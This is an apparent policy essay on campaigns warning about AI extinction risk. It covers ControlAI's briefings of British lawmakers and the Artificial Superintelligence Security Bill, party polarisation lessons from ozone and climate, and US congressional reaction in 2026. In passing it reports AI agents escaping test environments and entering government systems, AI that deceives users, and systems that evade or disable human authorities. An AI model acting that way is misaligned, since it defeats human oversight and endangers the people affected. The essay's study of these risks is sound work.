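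None of these studies counted letters or calls to a representative, which many campaigns ask for. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting people to support climate action publicly, politically and financially. A similar experiment on AI could warn one group about extinction, warn another about jobs and show a third nothing, then count how many people in each group wrote to their legislator.

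### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers measured the effect of a message within minutes or hours. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then, the people who had read a politician's statement wanted the same policies as those who hadn't. Few people would remember a three-paragraph statement after two months in which Donald Trump won the US election and Germany's government collapsed. A film, a book or a message repeated by friends might leave a stronger impression.

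The Existential Risk Observatory didn't test how long the effects it found lasted, but it cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist. If half persisted, its participants' average estimate of the risk would settle at about 17 per cent, 3.4 points higher than before. The follow-up on AI and jobs is a reason to expect a smaller lasting effect.

A campaign for a bill that comes to a vote next week can succeed even if people forget its message within a month. Forgetting matters much more for a campaign to prepare voters for a danger that may be ten years away, which would have to keep repeating its warning.

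## What briefing lawmakers has achieved

Legislators who accept a warning can propose a law as well as sign a petition. ControlAI has spent about two years trying to get British legislators to do so, and has published figures on its progress. By September 2026 it had more than 125 named supporters and a bill before Parliament, which the government had refused to back.

### Briefings and signatures

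ControlAI's staff meet a legislator, explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction, and then ask the legislator to publicly support a short statement. The statement cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It also describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

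Asking lawmakers to put their names on a public list matters as much as explaining the risk to them. An MP may worry about superintelligence but assume that colleagues would find the subject ridiculous. The list shows the MP that others are worried too and are willing to say so publicly. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, calls this building common knowledge. It might help in Washington, where members of Congress praised Soares's book in private but wouldn't endorse it.

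García Martínez, who gave the briefings, had no contacts in Parliament when she began in September 2024. Several MPs and their staff told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing her to colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

By May 2025 ControlAI had briefed more than 70 lawmakers. By February 2026 it had given 140 first briefings, 14 of them to staff only, and had over 100 supporters. About four in ten of the briefings were for MPs, and the rest were for members of the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 supporters by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings.

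Among legislators who had not already backed ControlAI's campaign, 48.5 per cent signed after a meeting. That looks a little better than the worked example, which assumed that 40 per cent of briefed legislators would come to believe the warning. But the rate leaves out everyone who never answered an invitation, and signing is weak evidence of belief, because the statement's sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, and a Labour MP could sign simply because the statement called on a Labour government to keep its promise.

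Some supporters also signed without being persuaded in a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings, a 48.5 per cent signing rate would account for only about 78 signatures. The other supporters signed by email or before their meeting began, probably in some cases because a colleague had signed.

ControlAI also asks the public to write to legislators, so its campaign isn't purely an inside strategy. British subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced roughly one signature for every two held. The worked example treated a legislator's act as equal to 250 letters. ControlAI's figures suggest that letters are even less effective than that at winning signatures, although they may have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

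According to lgonza, one ControlAI employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Several hearings on the risk and a new campaign to ban superintelligence followed. Getting meetings therefore doesn't depend on one talented person in London.

### From signatures to a bill

In December 2025, after the signatures, MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the danger in two debates. Lord Fairfax opened one by warning that Britain might have only five years to act, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. Lord Hunt opened the other by asking about an international moratorium, and Hansard records him thanking ControlAI for its support.

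In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs sponsored it.

Sobel then introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, one proposed by an ordinary MP instead of a minister. ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by evading or disabling human authorities. It would also restrict work leading up to such systems, create offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

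Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This letter is better evidence of conviction than the original statement. In May, 93 MPs and peers had endorsed binding regulation, and by September about three-quarters as many were willing to ask for a ban.

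The government refused, after putting off the question all year. In January a minister would not speculate about legislation, in February another promised to legislate "where necessary", and in July the government pointed to a bill meant to make regulation better for growth.

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, ministers said they would not back it but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A month later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers still couldn't agree on how far AI rules should go or which risks to cover.

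Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, because ministers control most of Parliament's time. MPs evidently did not debate this one at any length, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate planned for 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. Ben Lake, the Welsh MP who secured the later debate, supports ControlAI. Sobel accepted in PoliticsHome that the bill might not deliver an international agreement, but thought it would force the government to face the threat.

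### How much credit ControlAI deserves

lgonza and the co-author call the campaign one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. They are not independent judges. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns, including these four:

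| Campaign | Main method | Supporters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Private briefings | 125 lawmakers, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Pressure from constituents | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | Public campaign | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | Mass letter-writing | 412 MPs | 3½ years |
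| Conservative Environment Network | Network of Conservative MPs | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |

ControlAI's lead depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. If only MPs are counted, it gained about 35 a year, the same as Zero Hour and well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. The 16-month period also starts in December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. On the other hand, ControlAI had only about three people working on Parliament, and few MPs had heard of its subject. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge could draw on decades of hostility to the EU.

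The comparison can't show how many legislators would have taken up the issue anyway. García Martínez herself partly credits deepfakes, which made the harm from AI harder to ignore, and the speed of AI development. Other groups were also briefing MPs. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for their help (Hansard, 2025).

By the autumn, events were also drawing lawmakers' attention to AI risks. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cites AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered government systems. Those incidents could have prompted such a report even if ControlAI had never existed.

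ControlAI could have learned more about the effect of its briefings by inviting legislators in a random order. If the MPs it invited first had then spoken about superintelligence more often than those not yet invited, the briefings would be the most likely reason.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports similar experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, though not about catastrophic risks. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued large studies more than small ones, but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

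In another experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, without any public campaign.

The experiment with mayors is much stronger causal evidence than ControlAI's figures, but the mayors had an easy decision. Reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, and hardly anyone lobbies against them. A mayor can also order them directly, whereas a backbench MP who wants to ban superintelligence must persuade a government. The experiment suggests that ignorance sometimes prevents good policy. By September 2026 the British prime minister's office had received both a briefing and a draft bill, so ignorance was a poor explanation for its refusal.

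### Whether elites judge differently

Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, pooled 162 comparisons from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. He also examined 43 years of foreign policy surveys, and found that much of the difference in opinion between the groups came from characteristics such as education and sex rather than from any special expertise among elites. These findings cast doubt on the assumption, often made by people who favour informing elites first, that officials would handle a complicated warning better than voters.

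García Martínez had expected her meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to differ, but found that a legislator's background mattered more than party, such as whether they had trained in computer science or had a child who worked in technology. Many legislators were surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI to deceive its users.

Kertzer's experiments didn't concern extinction, and they gave both groups the same information. A briefing gives a legislator far more information than a short video gives a voter, and a chance to ask questions. If legislators end up better informed, the briefing itself is probably the reason, and an ordinary citizen might learn as much from one. The case for briefing legislators first therefore rests on their power and small number much more than on the idea that they have better judgment.

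### Who pays for the advice

Private influence can also look like capture, in which a group with money quietly gains control of policy. Brendan Bordelon made this case in an October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

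Critics feared that these fellows would turn Congress's attention to the risk of extinction and away from the harm AI was already causing. They also suspected that licensing rules meant to prevent a catastrophe would protect the leading AI companies from new competitors. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic made that suspicion more plausible.

Horizon replied that its programme didn't promote particular policies. Outside funding for congressional fellows also wasn't new. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so an office that turned down every externally funded fellow might have to rely more on company lobbyists.

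These replies explain why Congress accepts such help, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. A funder doesn't need to instruct its fellows if applicants already share its concerns. Still, Bordelon's evidence concerned who had access to Congress, which doesn't prove that the fellows changed a decision.

This charge applies less to ControlAI because much of its influence is visible. Its supporters' names are public, Lord Hunt thanked it in the House of Lords, and the press reported that ControlAI had written Sobel's bill. Opponents can still object that a pressure group is drafting criminal law, but voters know which MPs to hold responsible.

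### Briefings without public pressure

ControlAI got most of what a backbencher can give. Signing a statement, making a speech or introducing a bill takes an MP some time and may cause some embarrassment. A ban would cause ministers much more trouble, since AI companies would fight it and some might invest elsewhere. While ControlAI was briefing Parliament, those companies and their allies also met ministers hundreds of times, and ControlAI met them about once.

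The campaigns in the table that came closest to changing the law mobilised the public. The Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and the government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign's launch. The People's Pledge preceded the 2016 referendum on EU membership. These campaigns suggest that ministers need a reason to act beyond the number of MPs who ask. They don't show that ControlAI would succeed by sending more emails, because both causes were already popular.

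Support built through briefings can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which gives it some protection, but it would still have to brief many new MPs after a change of government.

Two years is a short time to pass a law, and the briefings may prove more useful later. If an accident creates demand for action, some people in Parliament will already understand the subject and have a draft bill ready, just as the early bioterrorism briefings prepared a few American leaders before the anthrax letters. Private persuasion might also win the narrower security measures that ministers were considering in September, because these would cost the industry less than a ban.

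## Whether public debate makes a risk partisan

People who prefer private briefings fear that a public campaign would polarise opinion along party lines and end the kind of cross-party support that ControlAI has won in Parliament. Once one party takes up a danger, the other party's voters may start to doubt it, giving their legislators a reason to oppose any remedy.

Party division can block a law, but people disagree about whether publicity causes the division or party leaders and industries do. If publicity causes it, well-known risks should usually divide the parties, and the division should appear soon after the publicity. If leaders and industries cause it, a famous risk can remain a bipartisan concern while both parties' leaders take it seriously, and an obscure one can turn partisan once somebody proposes an expensive law.

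### How voters take cues from politicians

Most people don't have a considered opinion on atmospheric chemistry or AI licensing, so they tend to adopt the views of politicians they trust. Political scientists call politicians' signals on an issue elite cues. A Republican who hears a Republican senator call a treaty a threat to jobs learns what Republicans think of it. Cues can also push people away from a position, and the same voter may turn against the treaty after hearing a Democrat praise it.

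In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of Americans' scepticism about climate change and compared it with politicians' messages in the news. Messages from leading Democrats tended to come before rises in Republican scepticism. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science also became more sceptical of it.

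The experiment shows that such a backlash can happen. The polls are weaker evidence of how much of the real division it explains, because a proposal for a costly climate law could both put more Democrats in the news and make Republicans warier of the science.

Party cues also have less influence in some conditions. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, while getting people to think harder did not. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, tested cues from 70 real news articles. Most people barely changed their policy views, according to the summary in Poliscidata's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. But the effect of a single article is a poor guide to the effect of hearing the same cue for twenty years.

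### Ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Newspapers put the warning on their front pages, and the television comedy *All in the Family* worked it into an episode. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols before the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

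DuPont, the largest manufacturer, ran newspaper advertisements questioning the evidence, and in 1980 the industry set up a lobbying group to resist wider limits. The Reagan administration at first showed little interest. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont endorsed international limits, which would create a market for the substitutes it hoped to sell.

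Reagan's officials still disagreed. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the press ridiculed him. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, wanted a treaty, and Reagan sided with them. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 the following March.

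Thirteen years of publicity had not divided the parties. Later, in 1995, the Republicans Tom DeLay and John Doolittle introduced bills in the House to undo or delay the end of CFC production, but by then the companies had invested in substitutes, and the bills failed.

### Climate change

Climate change also became widely known without immediately becoming partisan. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate, and newspaper coverage rose sharply, as Schoch-Spana and colleagues recount. While campaigning for president that summer, George H. W. Bush promised to act on climate change. In the 1990s, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming.

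In *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay for general readers, Merkley and Stecula date the partisan division over climate change to the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Before then, Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about the climate. By 2000, Gallup found a 14-point gap between the parties in the share of people who worried a great deal about climate change, and by 2017 the gap was 49 points.

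Senators objected to the cost before their voters divided over climate science. In July 1997 they voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, after Vice President Al Gore flew to Japan to help rescue the negotiations.

Politicians then appeared in a growing share of climate news, from about a quarter of the coverage around the time of Kyoto to over half by 2014. Most of these politicians were Democrats, and between 90 and 100 per cent of their messages supported climate science or action to limit warming. Republicans' messages were less clear. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20 per cent of them cast doubt on the science.

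Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is the best example for people who blame publicity for making risks partisan. It made climate change a top news story, and in 2007 Gore featured in more than half of Fox News Channel's stories on the subject. Three-quarters of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him. The Breakthrough Institute essay concludes that campaigners often face "a trade-off between salience and politicization", because an issue that gets more attention also attracts politicians.

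Even so, the film drew attention to climate change through a man whom Republicans had voted against six years earlier. The coverage after Hansen's testimony had focused attention through a scientist, and no comparable party gap opened for almost a decade. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how climate, once a "hard" issue that seemed to require expertise, eventually became for many people an "easy" one that they could judge by party loyalty.

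### The part played by fossil fuel companies

The climate experts interviewed for the Johns Hopkins study put more blame on industry. Limiting emissions threatened companies and whole economies. Schoch-Spana and colleagues write that industry created think tanks, spread misleading messages and persistently lobbied politicians. They cite a count of 224 publications on global warming from conservative think tanks between 1990 and 1997, 159 of which tried to discredit the case for it. The interviewees had spent years fighting these opponents, so they may overestimate their influence. They acknowledged that early climate models were crude and that some objections from other scientists were respectable.

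Organised denial of climate change started before the publicity about it. The literature review *Climate change denial skepticism* traces this denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century, when few voters had heard of the greenhouse effect.

Merkley and Stecula doubt that this campaign reached many voters directly. They found that people who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles about the climate between 1984 and 2014, and became less common over time. The campaign peaked in the late 1990s, but most of the growth in the party gap came later. News about genetically modified food quoted dissenting experts far more often than climate news did, yet Americans' views on genetically modified food never split sharply by party.

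George Marshall replied to them in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that a confident performer with a good story will always persuade people better than a nervous scientist full of caveats. If he is right, counting appearances understates the deniers' influence.

Industry money may also have divided voters mainly through politicians, which would reconcile much of this evidence. Merkley and Stecula accept that organised denial could have been an important influence on Republican office holders. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, still proposed a cap on emissions. Americans for Prosperity, a group backed by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, then persuaded hundreds of politicians, nearly all Republicans, to sign a pledge against climate taxes. By Barack Obama's second term, more than 40 per cent of Republican messages in the news opposed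 climate science or action. On this account, the lobby helped divide voters by using an inside strategy on their leaders.

Britain is a useful comparison because its public heard the same warnings about climate change. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, took up the subject in 1988, and 20 years later the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. The agreement between the parties lasted only as long as their leaders maintained it, and in 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

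Ozone depletion and climate change differ in too many ways to isolate one reason why only climate change divided the parties. A handful of companies made CFCs and could profit from replacing them, while oil companies had no substitute that would earn them as much. American politics was also less partisan in 1987. But publicity alone can't explain the difference, because the public heard a great deal about both dangers. Party leaders and the cost to industry explain it better, and publicity deepened the divide when a party politician became the public face of climate change.

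### Party division over AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023. Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects from AI, but Republicans were less willing to regulate it. That gap showed signs of narrowing over the year, and by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported regulation. ChatGPT and the first open letters made AI far better known during the same period, so if publicity affected these officials' views, it did not widen the gap.

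A partisan gap in public support for AI development opened after the 2024 election. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), an ongoing project, surveys 11 Americans a day and had reached 8,551 people by the end of May 2026. Support for further development fell from 0.99 to 0.46 on a scale from −3 to 3. From December 2024, Republicans supported it more than Democrats did. Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Jones suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in power.

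*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* (Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 2025) reported a 13-point gap between the parties on AI's environmental effects, smaller than for any other industry in the poll. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported that concern had grown a year later.

Other polls from 2026 differ widely in how divided the parties appear. They include three from YouGov: one from May (YouGov, 2026), *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* from July, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) from September. The table also uses University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters.

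| View | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least some risk to society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI is moving too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
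| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Approve of Donald Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, September | 4% | 40% | 36 |

Almost everyone sees some risk, but Democrats are more likely to call it very serious. The gap is widest when the question names Trump, as elite cue theory would predict.

The three polls on the speed of AI are not strictly comparable, though they seem to show the partisan gap more than doubling between May and September, while campaigners were paying for more videos. The September poll came from a different pollster than the two YouGov polls in May and July. In July about one person in ten chose none of the three main answers, whereas in May those answers accounted for everybody. Gallup (2026) found that the partisan gap in trust had narrowed. Republicans still trusted AI most, but their trust had also fallen the most in a year,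 from 41 to 35 per cent.

The party gap has probably widened since 2024, at least in support for developing AI. In Jones's survey, the gap opened before the Future of Life Institute began funding video creators and before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so the timing fits the change of government better than it fits these campaigns. The campaigns could have widened the gap further, but nobody has polled people who saw the videos separately from those who didn't.

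Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

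### Alliances and political money

Campaigners have tried to keep AI risk from becoming partisan. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by April 2026 a declaration on AI policy had the support of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. Its demands included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Many of these supporters don't share the fear of extinction, so they may disagree over a law aimed only at superintelligence.

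The alliance still lets a Republican hear a warning about AI from someone on the right, which was much rarer with climate change after 2006. The alliance would help less if one politician came to dominate the coverage. Sanders plausibly could, since he appeared with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research in a viral video about superhuman AI.

Party conflict over AI and jobs is also growing, and people worried about extinction have contributed little to it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, describes AI as a new arena of party conflict. It gives the example of Sanders, who released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, then joined Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in proposing a halt to new data centres.

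The other side has super PACs, political action committees that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, those backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump call people in AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and favouring Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, started his own super PAC and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

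Laws seem to have provoked these groups more than videos did. Leading the Future, which investors and OpenAI's president helped fund, started in August 2025, when states were considering AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The group supports candidates from both parties, because a company that wants light regulation gains little from making an enemy of either. Anthropic has given $20 million to a rival organisation led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one. So far the money divides each party at least as much as it divides Democrats from Republicans.

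Merve Hickok sees policymakers dividing into those who embrace AI safety and those who, like the Trump administration in early 2026, push back against it.

### What silence would prevent

If leaders and lobbies cause most of the partisan division over a risk, avoiding public debate does little to prevent it. They will hear about a costly bill whether or not voters do. AI companies and investors fought California's SB 1047 before most Californians knew it existed. Some dangers also can't be kept quiet. COVID-19 became widely known without a campaign, and American voters divided over it within months as party leaders' messages diverged.

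In the worked example, the video raised the law's chances by half a percentage point after side effects, while a partisan dispute lowered them by 1.5 points. The video would therefore do net harm by provoking a dispute only if it raised the chance of one by more than about 33 percentage points, for example from 40 to 75 per cent. If lobbying already makes a dispute 70 per cent likely, the video can add at most 30 points, which is too little to do net harm.

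Publicity can still make a dispute start sooner. Misinformation tends to flourish when people are paying attention to politics, according to *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025), and a politician gains more from taking sides on an issue that voters have heard of. If a campaigner expects a quiet vote next month on a bill that no company opposes, they have a good reason to wait until after the vote before seeking publicity.

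Such bills are rare among those that limit what AI companies can build. For the others, saying nothing to the public could make voters rely more on party cues, because a super PAC's advertisement may be the first thing they hear about the law. The experiments that gave people facts about a particular policy suggest that people who know what a proposal would do rely less on their party's position. A campaign that explains a bill is therefore more likely to have this effect than one that only says AI could kill everyone.

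## Whether public alarm changes what governments do

A public warning that doesn't divide the parties can still leave policy unchanged. Political scientists have found that how often governments do what voters want depends heavily on how much voters care. In September 2026 a warning about extinction from AI reached a far larger audience than any campaign video had. By early December, the US government had obtained voluntary promises from six AI companies, but Congress had passed no law in response.

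### When governments follow public opinion

In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro published a study of 357 shifts in American opinion on policy between 1935 and 1979. When the policy later changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Policy and opinion moved together more often after large, lasting shifts on issues that people cared about. In some cases, politicians may have led opinion instead of following it.

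Paul Burstein's 2003 review found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases studied, and that its effect was stronger on salient issues. But researchers mostly study issues that the public already cares about, so this figure probably overstates the public's influence on other issues. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips's 2012 study of 39 policies across the American states found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though a match was more likely on salient issues.

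A legislator can safely ignore a view that 80 per cent of voters hold if they all choose candidates based on the economy. In 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers. Only 54 senators voted for the checks, six fewer than the bill needed. Senators knew that the minority who opposed the checks were more likely to choose candidates based on the issue.

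### Rich citizens and quiet issues

Some research suggests that ordinary voters have very little influence on policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They compared the views of people on middle incomes, people richer than 90 per cent of the population, and organised interest groups. Once they accounted for the views of the other two groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference to what the government did. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the policies that one in five affluent people supported, and 45 per cent of those that four in five supported.

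Gilens and Page measured the influence of the rich, not of officials or experts, so their finding supports informing policy elites first less strongly than it seems to. A dentist can be in the richest tenth of the population without ever meeting a legislator, and is as likely as anyone else to hear about AI from a video.

Other political scientists also dispute the finding. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same questions and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine in ten of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Omar Bashir argued that the original method would tend to miss any influence ordinary citizens had. Gilens has replied that if the middle class mostly wins when the rich agree with it, it wins through luck rather than power.

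Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) found that company managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan usually got the rules they wanted on hostile takeovers. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers had much less success on executive pay once the public was angry about it.

AI regulation is at least as technical as takeover law, and the companies know far more about their models than any legislator does. On Culpepper's account, public alarm should weaken that advantage, but the alarm has to last until officials have written the detailed rules. He also doesn't claim that angry voters get the particular law that campaigners want.

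Public alarm can help pass a bill that somebody has already prepared, as it did with the 1962 US drug law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for more than two years, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 The Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. By October, Congress had unanimously passed a version of Kefauver's bill. Companies have had to prove that new drugs work ever since, but the law left out his measures to lower drug prices.

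### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, quit Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares in the company. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, as Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

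Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The post's main claim wasn't new, since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20. But Coxon had just given up a valuable job to say it, and a senior employee of the company he had left confirmed it in one blunt sentence. This somewhat supports Soares's advice to speak plainly, although many earlier blunt warnings had reached hardly anyone.

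In the worked example, a million viewers raised a law's chances by 1 percentage point. That rate can't hold for 110 million, because it would raise the chances by more than 100 points. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views, and many of the readers couldn't vote in the United States. The ten-thousandth letter to a legislator also has much less effect than the tenth.

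### Congress

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. Others promoted their existing bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several of these bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that senators were still negotiating.

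| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make developers publish their safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Federal testing programme | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks, including loss of control |
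| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a way for humans to shut down powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order it |
| Senate draft | Negotiators from both parties | Give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws |
| Pause | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence |

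About a year after introducing their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The leaders were much less interested. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. He said companies that wanted to slow down could do it themselves. The House had four working days left before the November election.

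Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a joint bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, the Republican leading the talks, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, both said there would be no committee action before the election.

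### From "hoax" to accord

The companies' leaders joined in the weekend after Coxon's post. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety". Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down, and suggested that the government let the largest companies coordinate to do so. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) describe both in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect.

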